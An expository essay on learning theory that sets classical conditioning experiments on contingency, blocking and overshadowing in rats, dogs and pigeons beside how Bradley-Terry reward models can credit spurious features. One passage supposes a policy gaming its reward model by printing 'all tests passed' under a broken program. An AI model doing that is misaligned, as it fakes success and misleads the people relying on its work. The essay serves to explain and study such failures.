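# Contingency, blocking and cue competition as protection against spurious associations in animals and reward models

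## What do conditioned animals and reward models each learn?

In classical conditioning, an animal learns to anticipate one event from another. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who first studied it systematically, found that a dog salivates at the sound of a metronome once the sound has come before food often enough. A reward model is a program that scores responses written by an AI system. It learns to do so from many cases in which people chose between two responses, and developers then use its scores to train the AI system.

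Animals and reward models can both learn spurious associations, because most of the things that accompany a shock or a person's preference have nothing to do with it. From the 1960s onward, psychologists found that animals do not link everything that occurs together. An animal learns little about a cue if the outcome is just as likely without it. It also learns little about a new cue that accompanies one it already relies on, an effect called blocking. Blocking is one form of cue competition, in which the presence of some cues reduces what the animal learns about others. Whether reward models have any comparable protection matters in practice, because developers train AI systems to produce whatever these models score highly.

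### Measuring fear in a rat

Much of the classic evidence comes from a procedure that William Estes and B. F. Skinner introduced in 1941. In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Leon Kamin describes the version he ran on more than 1,000 rats at McMaster University. A hungry rat first learns to press a bar for food. Food becomes available at irregular times, every two and a half minutes on average, so the rat presses at a steady rate. Conditioning begins after five two-hour sessions. Four times in each session, a noise or a light comes on for three minutes, followed immediately by a half-second electric shock. The rat cannot prevent either event, and the bar still yields food throughout. Within a few pairings, the rat almost stops pressing while the noise is on.

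A cue is an initially neutral event, such as a noise, that may come to predict an outcome. An outcome is an event that matters to the animal without training, such as food or shock. Psychologists call the cue a conditioned stimulus and the outcome an unconditioned stimulus.

Kamin measured fear of the cue by the suppression ratio:

B / (A + B)

Here B is the number of bar presses during the cue, and A is the number in an equal period just before it. A lower ratio indicates more fear. Suppose a rat makes 30 presses in the three minutes before the noise. If it also makes 30 during the noise, the ratio is 0.50 and the noise has had no effect. If it makes 10, the ratio is 0.25. If it makes none, the ratio is 0, which is complete suppression.

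Rescorla (1968) points out in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* that a ratio is better than a plain count of presses because some rats press faster than others. (He uses the same formula with the letters A and B exchanged.) But the ratio depends on hunger as well as fear. In an experiment that Blackman reviews in *Conditioned Suppression and the Effects of Classical Conditioning on Operant Behavior*, rats pressed less, but not so much less that they missed more than about a tenth of the available food. The ratio therefore works well for comparing groups of rats on the same feeding schedule, but less well as an absolute measure of fear.

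Acquisition pairs a cue with an outcome, and extinction then presents the cue without the outcome. Annau (1960) used both procedures on 40 rats in *The Effects of the Intensity of the Unconditioned Stimulus on the Acquisition*, a thesis that Kamin supervised. The cue was white noise and the outcome was a shock, which differed in strength for each group of eight rats. The rats received four pairings a day for ten days. At 0.28 milliamperes they flinched at the shock but kept pressing through the noise, with a mean ratio of 0.51 over the last five days. The mean was 0.24 at 0.49 milliamperes and 0.03 at 0.85. Rats at 0.85 milliamperes or more had almost stopped pressing during the noise by the second day.

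Annau then stopped giving the shock. He counted a rat's fear as extinguished once the ratio reached 0.50 on two successive trials. This took a median of 6 trials for rats that had received the 0.49-milliampere shock and 17.5 for rats that had received the 0.85-milliampere shock. Half the rats that had received the strongest shock, 2.91 milliamperes, had still not met the criterion after 40 trials.

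A rat with a ratio of 0.50 after extinction may still retain some of what it learned. Annau recounts that Estes and Skinner extinguished the fear of a tone within a single session and found that it returned the next day. In a doctoral thesis, Reberg (1971) continued extinction far beyond the point at which suppression vanished, then presented the old cue together with a second cue that the rats still feared. The old cue still added somewhat to the fear. A ratio of 0.50 therefore shows that a cue presented alone does not interrupt pressing, but it is weaker evidence that the rat has no association with the cue. This matters because many experiments on blocking rely on ratios close to 0.50.

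### Scoring responses

A reward model learns from comparisons. An AI system produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Sometimes a carefully prompted language model picks instead, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it easier to compare two responses than to score each one, and their comparisons are often more reliable.

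A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training models for reasoning, describes a typical case. Its developers took an existing language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, added a layer that converts its last internal state into a score, and trained the result on human comparisons. They found that one pass through the data worked best. Such a reward model has already learned a great deal before this training begins, whereas Kamin deliberately used rats with no experience of his experiments.

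The developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(a) − r(b) is the margin. The predicted probability is 0.50 at a margin of 0, about 0.73 at a margin of 1, and about 0.88 at a margin of 2. A margin of −2 gives about 0.12, because the formula is symmetric in the two responses.

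Developers fit the model by adjusting it to reduce the loss, −log σ(margin), where the margin is now the score of the response the person chose minus the score of the other. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by 2. Training therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the correction after each comparison is larger when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability.

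The formula uses only the margin between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, so we can't tell from a score of 7 for a poem and 3 for a proof which is the better piece of work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. *IRPM* (2026) reports growing use of another design, the generative reward model, in which a language model acts as a judge. But Bradley-Terry models remain in wide use, and their simple form makes it possible to ask exactly what they learn.

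The next stage is to train an AI system against the score. Engineers call this system the policy. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this could carry the policy a long way from sensible language, so developers also penalise it for departing from a reference model, usually the same system as it was before this stage. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues give the policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty:

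π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The probability of response y to prompt x is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

This factor can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability, and the reward model scores one of them higher by 1. The reward model then predicts that people would choose that response 73% of the time. If β is 0.5, the best policy produces it about seven times as often as the other. If β is 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. A small amount of undeserved credit in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on the policy.

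Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using the same loss but no separate reward model. It replaces the score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's probability for it.

### Coincidence, redundancy and cause

Suppose people compare two computer programs written for the same request, and they prefer programs that work. Whether a program works is a cause of their preference, because repairing a broken program and changing nothing else changes their choices.

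Suppose the preferred programs also happen to contain longer comments, though nobody chose them for that reason. Long comments are then a coincidental feature, meaning they accompany the outcome in this batch of comparisons without contributing to it.

Finally, suppose that every working program ends with the line "all tests passed" and no broken program does. The line is a redundant feature. It predicts people's choices extremely well, but anyone who already knows whether the program works learns nothing more from it.

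Rats can face the same difficulties. Some shocks may fall during a tone by chance, or a light may come on together with a noise that already signals shock. But what counts as a mistake differs between rats and reward models. No cue in Kamin's chamber causes the shock, since the experimenter's equipment delivers both the cues and the shock. A rat that predicts shock from the noise has learned correctly, because all it can do in that situation is predict. A reward model that relies on the line "all tests passed" can predict people's choices perfectly and still have learned the wrong thing if the aim was to recognise working programs.

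We therefore need to say which features ought to count. We call a property of a response a quality feature if it determines how good the response is, and a spurious feature if it correlates with preference in the training data without determining quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, distinguish the two by imagining an intervention. If a response's spurious features change while its quality features stay fixed, people's preferences should stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues instead use a statistical test, in which a spurious feature makes no difference to average quality among responses to the same prompt that match on every other listed feature.

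Neither definition fully fits real data, because people may like a feature that has no bearing on quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Confidence then causes the choice but is still a spurious feature of the response. Moya and colleagues allow for this by calling a feature spurious when it should not determine what the policy does, even if it influences the people who make the comparisons. But it is hard to see how any learner could discover from the choices alone that people were choosing badly. Protection against coincidental associations would not help, because the feature really does influence the choices.

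Exact redundancy is a different problem, which Lamparth and colleagues have to exclude by assumption. If the line "all tests passed" appears under all working programs and no others, no two programs differ in only one of these features, so comparing programs cannot show which feature deserves the credit. More comparisons of the same kind will not help, although they would tend to break up a chance association, such as one with long comments. If a learner does favour one of two duplicate features, the reason must be how it learns or what it knew beforehand.

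How credit is divided among cues may not matter for the rat in its chamber, as long as its predictions are accurate. It matters for a reward model once developers train a policy on the scores, because the policy can separate features that always occurred together in the comparisons. For example, printing "all tests passed" under a broken program is much easier than repairing the program. If the reward model gives that line part of the credit, the policy can raise its score by printing the line and leaving the program broken.

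On the traditional account of conditioning, nothing stops a learner from giving credit to features that are merely coincidental or redundant. In *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), Rescorla quotes several textbooks that describe repeated pairing with an outcome as enough to make a neutral cue produce a response. If those textbooks were right, a rat should come to fear any tone that was on during enough of its shocks, no matter how many other shocks it received in silence.

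## Is it enough for two events to occur together?

Psychologists had some reason to think that pairings determine what an animal learns. Annau's rats became more afraid of the noise as its pairings with shock accumulated, and conditioning usually fails if too much time separates the cue from the outcome. In early theories, such as Clark Hull's, the strength of a learned response depended mainly on the number of pairings.

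Counting how often a cue and an outcome occur together leaves out how often the outcome occurs without the cue. Suppose we divide a rat's session into 100 equal intervals. A tone is on in 20 of them, and 10 of those 20 contain a shock. If the other 80 intervals contain no shocks, the tone is a useful warning. If 40 of the 80 contain a shock, a shock is as likely in silence as during the tone, even though the number of pairings is still 10.

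The contingency between a cue and an outcome measures this difference. It is how much more likely the outcome is with the cue than without it:

ΔP = P(outcome given cue) − P(outcome given no cue)

In the example, ΔP is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 when no shocks occur in silence, and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 when 40 of the 80 silent intervals contain a shock. If 60 of them do, ΔP is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the tone marks a relatively safe period despite its 10 pairings with shock.

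### The right comparison group

The choice between pairings and contingency first became pressing in the design of control groups. To show that a rat has associated a tone with shock, an experimenter needs other rats that have had the same experience without the association. A popular choice was to give the control rats both tones and shocks, but never close together. Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, objected that this "explicitly unpaired" arrangement replaces one contingency with another. No shock comes for some minutes after the tone, so ΔP is negative and the tone can come to signal safety. If the paired rats show more fear than the unpaired rats, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the paired rats learning about danger and how much from the unpaired rats learning about safety.

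He proposed a "truly random" control instead. The experimenter schedules cues and outcomes independently, for example with two separate random timers, so that they coincide only by chance. The cue also must not predict the outcome at any later time in the session, so a tone that reliably came half an hour before a shock would not be random.

Rescorla rejected the objection that the chance pairings might themselves produce conditioning, because it assumes that pairing is sufficient, which is the point in dispute. He added that if a few chance pairings spoil a control for learning about danger, then a few chance non-pairings should spoil a control for learning about safety. The proper control for learning about safety would then be to follow every cue with the outcome, which is absurd.

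This argument holds even if rats in the random group react to the tone. Repeated shocks might make a rat react to any sudden sound. The random group shows how large such effects are, and the experimenter measures learning about danger or safety as a difference from that level.

### Adding shocks in silence

Rescorla (1966), in *Predictability and number of pairings in Pavlovian fear conditioning*, tested the two views in dogs. The dogs first learned to keep jumping over a hurdle to avoid shocks that came without warning, and Rescorla took faster jumping as a sign of greater fear. He then confined them to one side of the box for five sessions of tones and unavoidable shocks. Kremer's (1968) thesis, *Pavlovian Conditioning and the Random Control Procedure*, describes the three schedules. The random group received 24 tones and 24 shocks an hour, with no relation between them. A positive group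 received only the shocks that fell within 30 seconds of the start of a tone, and a negative group received only those that fell outside that period.

When the tone later sounded while the dogs were free to jump, the positive group jumped much faster and the negative group much more slowly. The random group did not change its rate, although it had experienced at least as many pairings as the positive group. But, as Kremer points out, the groups also differed in how many shocks they had received. This difference could have affected how readily they jumped at any sound.

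Rescorla's first experiment of 1968 addressed this problem. On five successive days, 24 rats each heard twelve two-minute tones in a two-hour session, with the bar removed from the chamber. Eight rats received 12 shocks a session at random times, about 2.4 of them during the tones, which took up a fifth of the session. Another eight had the same schedule without the shocks outside the tones, so they had as many pairings as the first eight but only about 2.4 shocks a session. The last eight also received about 2.4 shocks a session, but at random times.

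The rats then went back to pressing the bar for food. After two sessions to let their pressing recover, Rescorla played the tone four times a session without any shocks. Pressing dropped sharply only in the rats that had received all their shocks during the tone. The other two groups had suppression ratios near 0.50. One had received as many tone-shock pairings as the fearful rats and the other as many shocks in total, so neither number can explain the fear.

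His second experiment varied both probabilities across ten groups of eight rats. The table gives the probability of shock in each two-minute period. The expected numbers of shocks over the five training sessions follow from the schedule.

| Shock probability with tone | Shock probability without tone | ΔP | Expected shocks during tones | Expected shocks in all | Suppression by the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
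| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 24 | Strongest of the 0.4 groups |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 24 | 48 | Weaker |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 24 | 72 | Weaker still |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 24 | 120 | Little or none (ratio near 0.50) |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 12 | 12 | Strongest of the 0.2 groups |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 | 36 | Weaker |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 12 | 60 | Little or none (ratio near 0.50) |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 | Considerably more than in the 0.4–0.4 group |
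| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 | 30 | Little or none (ratio near 0.50) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Little or none (ratio near 0.50) |

Among groups with the same shock probability during the tone, every difference was statistically reliable on the first test day. The four groups with a ΔP of 0 did not differ from one another, although one had received no shocks and another about 120. Rats that had about 6 shocks during tones and none in silence were more afraid of the tone than rats that had about 24 during tones and many more in silence. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the pairing view.

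Rescorla found no reliable differences between the groups in how fast the rats pressed when the tone was off, so it is unlikely that the extra shocks made them too afraid of the chamber to leave any pressing for the tone to suppress. He took more seriously the possibility that shocks in silence draw a rat's attention to other things, so that it fails to notice the tone during the test. That could explain why a tone produces less fear, but not why a tone would actively reduce fear, as it had in the dogs of the negative group.

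### Cues that signal safety

A cue that reduces the response to an expected outcome is a conditioned inhibitor. It is hard to detect when presented alone, because a rat that is not afraid of a tone may have learned that the tone means safety or learned nothing about it. Rescorla (1969) used two indirect tests in *Conditioned Inhibition of Fear Resulting from Negative CS-US Contingencies*.

One test measures how slowly a rat comes to fear the suspected inhibitor. Two groups of rats first received shocks at random times, but never during a tone or the two minutes after it. One group received an average of 0.4 shocks per two minutes and the other 0.1. All the rats then received a shock after half of the tones. The 0.4 group was slower to fear the tone than rats that had received random training at the same shock rate, rats whose safety signal had been a flashing light, and the 0.1 group. The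 last comparison matters most because familiarity with a cue can itself slow later learning about it, and the 0.4 and 0.1 groups had heard the tone equally often. They differed only in how often they had been shocked in its absence.

The other test adds the suspected inhibitor to a cue that the rat already fears. Rescorla played tones to four more groups of rats and gave them shocks only when the tone was off, at rates of 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8 per two minutes. He then trained all of them to fear a flashing light until they hardly pressed while it was on. When he added the tone to the light, the rats that had learned to treat the tone as safe resumed some of their pressing, and those that had received shocks at a higher rate pressed more.

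Both tests are needed because either result alone could have another explanation. A rat might be slow to learn about the tone because it ignored the tone, but a tone it ignored could not make the light less frightening. The tone might weaken the rat's reaction to the light by distracting it, but distraction should not slow learning about the tone itself.

A cue can become an inhibitor even when an outcome follows it every time. *Relative contingency learning in Pavlovian conditioning* (Murphy, 1999) describes an experiment by Cotton, Goodall and Mackintosh in which one food pellet always followed a cue. The cue acquired inhibitory properties because it signalled a reduction in the amount of food. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each pairing slightly strengthens a positive association.

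### Fear after random training

Kremer, however, found that rats can come to fear a randomly presented cue. In each of five sessions, the rats received 20 two-minute bursts of noise and 20 shocks, scheduled independently. When the noise first came on in the test, the rats almost stopped pressing, with a median suppression ratio of 0.01. Over the first four trials combined, the median was 0.29. Rescorla usually reported only such combined figures, which can hide fear that disappears after a trial or two. Even so, Kremer's combined ratio was well below 0.50, the value expected if the noise had no effect on pressing.

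Some of this fear may have arisen because, by chance, too many shocks fell during the noise. About 33 of the 100 shocks should have fallen then, but 42 did. The rats received 0.42 shocks per two minutes of noise and 0.29 per two minutes of silence, so the contingency they experienced was somewhat positive. In another of his groups, the shock rates in noise and silence were almost equal, with 34 shocks during the noise, and the combined ratio was 0.46. But even these rats had a median of 0.07 on the first trial, so the chance imbalance does not explain all of the fear.

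Kremer also ran an explicitly unpaired group, and its first ratio was 0.35. These rats were less afraid than the random group, so they may have learned that the noise was safe. Equally, both groups may have learned to fear the noise, with the unpaired group learning less. We cannot tell which from the data unless we already accept the random group as the neutral point. In a further experiment, he varied the stimulus conditions without ever making shock more likely during the noise, and suppression differed markedly. Random training therefore does not produce a single level of fear that could serve as a baseline everywhere.

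Part of the difficulty is that "no cue" is not well defined. Kremer's rats received shocks only on days when they also heard the noise, so noise and shock did go together over the whole experiment. In Murphy's numerical example, a rat receives 10 shocks in 20 minutes of tone and 10 in 20 minutes of silence, so ΔP per minute is 0. Adding 10 uneventful minutes in the home cage to the time without the tone lowers the probability of shock without the tone to 10/30 and raises ΔP to 0.17. Rats may well combine experience in this way. In a study by Baker that Murphy cites, a noise became a signal of safety even though the rats never received noise and shock in the same session.

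Murphy's own experiment avoided the ambiguity by marking every trial. A lever entered the chamber for ten seconds, 64 times a session, and on half of these trials a light came on with it. Food sometimes arrived when the lever withdrew. The absence of the light now had a definite meaning, namely a trial with the lever alone. Six groups of six rats received different probabilities of food:

| Food probability with light and lever | Food probability with lever alone | ΔP for the light |
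|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Murphy counted how often the rats pushed open the flap over the food tray. By the last third of the training sessions analysed, rats in the three groups with a ΔP of 0.5 did this more on trials with the light than the other rats did. The overall amount of food made no reliable difference to this effect, which also held among groups matched for the number of times food had followed the light. Rats for which the light was uninformative tended to press the lever instead, although pressing had no effect on the food. Contingency therefore matters for food as well as for shock, even when the experimenter controls what counts as the absence of the cue.

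Animals may also learn from a contingency of zero. Baker and Mackintosh found that rats exposed to unrelated tones and water were later slow to learn that the tone predicted either water or its absence. They concluded that the rats had learned the tone was irrelevant, though Murphy notes that others dispute this.

### Rates instead of trials

To calculate ΔP, someone must divide a session into trials or intervals, and a rat in a chamber has no obvious reason to divide its time as the experimenter does. Several theories avoid this step. Two that Murphy reviews, the scalar expectancy theory of John Gibbon and Peter Balsam and the waiting-time hypothesis of Herbert Jenkins and colleagues, hold that an animal compares the expected wait for the outcome during the cue with the expected wait in general. Charles Gallistel has proposed a similar account based on how common the outcome is under each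 condition. On these theories, an animal responds to a cue if the cue shortens the expected wait.

In Rescorla's first experiment of 1968, the rats that received shocks only during the tone had one shock for every 10 minutes of tone, but only one for every 50 minutes of the session. The tone therefore shortened the expected wait by a factor of 5. The rats that received 12 random shocks a session had one for every 10 minutes both during the tone and over the whole session, so the factor was 1 and the tone did not change the expected wait. Gallistel and Balsam take the base-2 logarithm of this factor to measure how much information the tone provides about when the next shock will come. A factor of 5 gives about 2.3 bits, and a factor of 1 gives 0 bits.

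The theories based on rates and the formula for ΔP make the same prediction about random training, but their predictions differ in other cases. Suppose a ten-second light comes on once a minute and food always follows it. There are 10 seconds of light and 60 seconds of session for each delivery of food, a factor of 6. If food follows only half of the lights, there are 20 seconds of light and 120 seconds of session per delivery, so the factor is still 6, but ΔP falls from 1 to 0.5. Gibbon and colleagues tested pigeons on schedules in which food followed between 10% and 100% of the lights. According to Murphy, when the researchers held the number of pairings constant and added lights without food, the speed of learning depended on the number of pairings and not on the proportion of lights that food followed. This favours the comparison of rates and shows that the older view was partly right.

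A result from Jenkins and Shattuck supports the same conclusion. When they added outcomes between trials, animals responded less to the cue, even when the same cue signalled every added outcome. ΔP should not have changed, because the outcome was no more likely without the cue than before. But if the light in our example came on every 30 seconds, with food each time, the factor would fall from 6 to 3.

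Rescorla's second experiment is hard to explain by comparing rates, though. In the three groups that received no shocks in silence, the tone shortened the expected wait for a shock by a factor of 5, whether the shock probability during the tone was 0.4, 0.2 or 0.1. Yet the rats were more afraid of the tone when the probability was higher. In his 1988 review, Rescorla described these as final levels of fear. If so, the factor alone does not determine how afraid a rat becomes. But the 0.1 group would have received only about six shocks on average during training, so it may not have finished learning.

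### Signalling the extra outcomes

Both ΔP and the simple comparison of rates wrongly predict that learning about a cue will be the same whether or not another signal precedes the outcomes that occur between trials. Both assume that these outcomes weaken learning only by making the outcome common without the cue, and the outcomes are equally frequent with or without the signal.

Extra outcomes interfere less with learning about a cue when another cue signals them. Paula Durlach added food between trials in experiments with pigeons that learned to peck a lit disc. Murphy reports that the extra food did less harm to learning about the disc when a different signal preceded it. Similarly, shocks given to rats before training slow later learning about a cue, but Baker and colleagues found that they do so less if another cue signals them. One explanation is that animals associate unsignalled outcomes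 with their surroundings, which then compete with the cue.

In the example from the start of this section, a tone was on in 20 intervals, 10 of which contained a shock, and 40 of the 80 silent intervals also contained a shock, so ΔP for the tone was 0. Now suppose a light comes on in exactly the 40 silent intervals that contained a shock. ΔP for the tone is still 0, because the shocks occur in the same intervals as before. But among the intervals without the light, the probability of shock is 0.5 with the tone and 0 without it. This difference of 0.5 is the tone's conditional contingency, the contingency that remains when we hold the other predictors fixed. The pigeons' behaviour is closer to this quantity than to plain ΔP. A theory based on rates can give the same answer, but only if the animal first sets aside the outcomes that the other signal explains.

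## Why does an animal learn little about a redundant cue?

In Durlach's experiments, pigeons learned more about a lit disc if a second signal accounted for the food that came when the disc was unlit. A second signal can also prevent learning. If an animal already expects an outcome because of one cue, it may learn almost nothing about a new cue, even if the outcome always follows it.

### Adding a light to a familiar noise

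Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, gave rats 16 trials in which a three-minute noise ended with a shock. By the last of these, the rats had almost stopped pressing the bar during the noise. In the next eight trials, a light came on with the noise, and the same shock followed. Kamin then presented the light alone. The table compares these rats with three other groups. In all four groups, every training trial ended with a shock. A ratio of 0.50 means the light had no effect on pressing.

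| Group | Training | Median suppression ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|
| Noise first | 16 trials of noise, then 8 of noise and light | 0.45 |
| Compound only | 8 trials of noise and light | 0.05 |
| Compound first | 8 trials of noise and light, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |
| Noise only | 24 trials of noise | 0.44 |

The compound-only rats were very afraid of the light, so eight trials were enough to learn about it. A dim light or too little training therefore can't explain why the noise-first rats didn't fear it.

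But the noise-first rats had also received 16 more shocks than the compound-only rats. The compound-first group controls for this, because it had the same trials as the noise-first group in the opposite order. The compound-first rats were more afraid of the light than the noise-first rats, even though they had last seen it four days before the test. They were less afraid than the compound-only rats, but further control groups showed that this delay could explain the difference.

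The noise-only rats had never seen the light before the test, and their ratio was 0.44. An unfamiliar light therefore disturbs pressing slightly, so the noise-first rats' ratio of 0.45 is not evidence of fear. As far as this test could detect, the noise-first rats had learned nothing from eight pairings of the light with shock, an effect called blocking.

Contingency alone cannot explain the result. The light had the same ΔP in the noise-first and compound-first groups, since both had the same trials in a different order. Its conditional contingency was 0 in both groups, because the noise always ended with a shock whether or not the light was on.

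The difference between the two orders is not always so large. In *Conditioning to the Elements of a Compound Stimulus*, a master's thesis from the same laboratory, Theodor (1965) repeated the comparison and obtained median ratios of 0.42 for noise-first rats and 0.32 for compound-first rats. The difference was statistically reliable, but even the compound-first rats were only slightly afraid of the light.

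When Kamin exchanged the two cues, earlier training with the light prevented learning about the noise just as completely. Blocking therefore favours the cue the animal learned about first, which need not be the better one. In another experiment, trials with noise and light ended with a shock, while trials with noise alone did not. Rats that began with this training learned to tell the two kinds of trial apart, and the light alone then gave a ratio of 0.13. Other rats had first learned to fear the noise. After 16 of the mixed trials, they still pressed no more during the noise alone than during the noise and light together, and they did not fear the light. Their earlier learning had kept them from using the only cue that distinguished shock from safety, though more training might have corrected this.

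Blocking also occurs when animals work for food. In *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning* (vom Saal, 1967), pigeons could earn food when they heard a tone and saw a pale red disc, but not when they heard a noise and saw a pale green one. Six pigeons that had already learned to use the colours came to rely less on the sounds than six that were trained with colours and sounds together from the start. Two more groups of six ruled out the possibility that just any earlier training would have this effect. Three smaller experiments in which pigeons learned about the sounds first were inconclusive.

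### Did the rats notice the light?

Kamin first suspected that the rats were attending so closely to the familiar noise that they did not notice the light. He checked this in 153 rats that had received 16 noise trials and at least one compound trial. When the light first appeared, their median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15. The change came before the trial ended, so the rats were reacting to the light and not to anything that followed it. The ratio rose in 106 rats, fell in 17 and stayed the same in 30.

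The animals could also learn about the light very quickly when it carried new information. Kamin trained two groups to fear the noise and then stopped giving shocks. One group received the noise with the light, and the other the noise alone. After a single trial without a shock, the suppression ratio was 0.31 for the first group and 0.02 for the second. When the first group later heard the noise without the light, they became more afraid again, so they had partly attributed the absence of shock to the light.

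A more sensitive test showed that blocked rats do learn a little. Kamin gave them four trials in which the light alone ended with a shock, to see whether their earlier experience would speed up learning. Their median ratio was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for rats that had never seen the light. He then tested rats that had received only one compound trial, followed by seven more trials with the noise alone. Their median was also 0.28. The blocked rats had therefore done all their detectable learning about the light on the first of their eight compound trials.

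### Making the outcome surprising

Rats learn about the added light if the shock changes when the light is introduced. Kamin repeated the standard procedure but increased the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes at the start of the compound trials. The light alone then gave a suppression ratio of 0.14 instead of 0.45. This recovery of learning is called unblocking. The greater fear produced by strong shocks does not explain it, because rats that received 4 milliamperes throughout had a ratio of 0.36, which was not reliably different from 0.45.

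Kamin concluded that an animal forms an association only if the outcome surprises it. On his account, a surprising shock makes a rat look back over what just happened and connect the shock with the cues that were present. If the noise has already led the rat to expect the shock, the rat has no reason to look back. Rescorla and Wagner later expressed a similar idea as a formula.

The idea also explains why rats learn something on the first compound trial. The unfamiliar light makes them slightly less sure that a shock is coming, as the rise in their ratio suggests, so the shock slightly surprises them. Kamin admitted that this reasoning was circular, because his only evidence of a rat's uncertainty was that it had not completely stopped pressing.

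However, several other results fit the idea that animals learn when an outcome surprises them. When Kamin gave only four noise trials before adding the light, the noise did not yet fully suppress pressing, and the rats learned something about the light, with a suppression ratio of 0.26. Blocking disappeared if he extinguished their fear of the noise before the compound trials, but if he extinguished it afterwards, the rats still showed no fear of the light. The ratio remained 0.45 when he tripled the number of compound trials to 24, as we should expect if the shock had stopped being surprising after the first few of them.

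In another experiment, Kamin kept the usual shock on the compound trials but added an unexpected second one five seconds later. This also allowed the rats to learn about the light. Rats that received both shocks from the beginning learned no faster than usual, so the second shock did not seem to work by making the outcome stronger. It might have made the rats think back to the light, as Kamin supposed, or made them more alert on the next trial, but his experiment could not separate these explanations.

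An outcome can be surprising in its location as well as its strength. In *Attenuation of blocking by a change in US locus*, Stickney and Donahoe (1983) trained rabbits with a tone and a mild shock beside one eye, until the rabbits moved the inner eyelid of that eye on at least 90% of trials. The researchers then added flashing lights to the tone. If they kept the shock beside the same eye, the rabbits responded much less to the lights alone than rabbits that had started with both cues. If they added the lights and moved the shock to the other eye, where the tone had not prepared the rabbits for it, blocking largely disappeared.

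The effect of a weaker outcome than expected is less clear. Haggbloom (1984), in *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem produced by a surprising reduction*, cites one study in which omitting an expected second shock restored learning and another in which weakening the shock did not. In his own experiment, rats ran along an alley for a large reward on some trials and a small one on others. When he removed the small reward and made the alley's brightness a further clue to the kind of trial, the rats learned about brightness, but rats that had never received the small reward did not. Haggbloom compares this change to a stronger shock, because removing the small reward made the two kinds of trial more different, so his result doesn't show that a disappointing outcome has the same effect as an unexpectedly large one.

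### Blocking after a single trial

Two explanations of blocking make different predictions about the first compound trial. If learning depends on how surprising the shock is, the noise should already reduce what a rat learns about the light on that trial. But Mackintosh (1975) and Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed that animals stop learning about a new cue once they find it redundant. The rats need at least one trial to find this out, so on the first compound trial they should learn as much about the light as rats with no earlier training.

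Kamin's finding that rats learned about the light only on the first compound trial seems to favour the second explanation. But he had not compared these rats with rats that received a single compound trial and no noise training, which might have learned more about the light.

In *Blocking of conditioned suppression with 1 or 10 compound trials*, Azorlosa and Cicala (1986) made this comparison in 18 rats that licked a tube for water. One group received 20 pairings of a ten-second noise with shock, while the other spent the same time in the chamber without either. Both groups then received a single trial in which noise and light together ended with a shock. When the light was presented four times the next day, it suppressed licking less in the rats with earlier noise training, so that training had reduced learning about the light on the first compound trial.

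On the first of the four presentations, however, both groups largely stopped licking. An earlier experiment by Azorlosa and Cicala suggests that this first reaction was a poor measure of what the rats had learned about the light, because rats that had received only noise and shock also stopped licking when they first saw it. The difference between the groups became clear only on later presentations. The earlier experiment also ruled out the possibility that earlier shocks cause blocking even when no cue predicts them. Rats that had received 20 unsignaled shocks before the compound trials still learned to fear the light.

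Mackintosh and his colleagues repeatedly failed to find blocking after one trial. Azorlosa and Cicala point out that in most of those experiments the rats without earlier training also learned very little from one trial, so there was almost nothing to block. They suspect the cues lasted too long for a single trial to have much effect. In one of the experiments, rats with earlier training did learn a good deal from a single compound trial, but the comparison group had previously seen one of the two cues without shock, which may have slowed its learning. These failures are therefore weak evidence against blocking on the first trial. Even if blocking can begin on the first trial, animals may still lose further attention to the redundant cue on later trials.

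### When neither cue is familiar

Cues can also compete when an animal first meets them together. Theodor recounts that in Pavlov's laboratory, Palladin combined a cold stimulus with a touch on the skin and followed them with acid in the dog's mouth. Later, the touch alone made the dog salivate, but the cold alone did not. Zeliony combined a tone with three lights before food, and the dog salivated to the tone but not to the lights. Dogs could learn about the cold or the lights when either was the only cue. Pavlov called this effect overshadowing and attributed it to the difference in strength between the cues.

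The dog may still have been able to use the weaker cue. Palladin later presented the stronger cue without acid while continuing to follow the compound with acid. The dog stopped responding to the stronger cue alone but kept responding to the compound, so the weaker cue must have affected its response.

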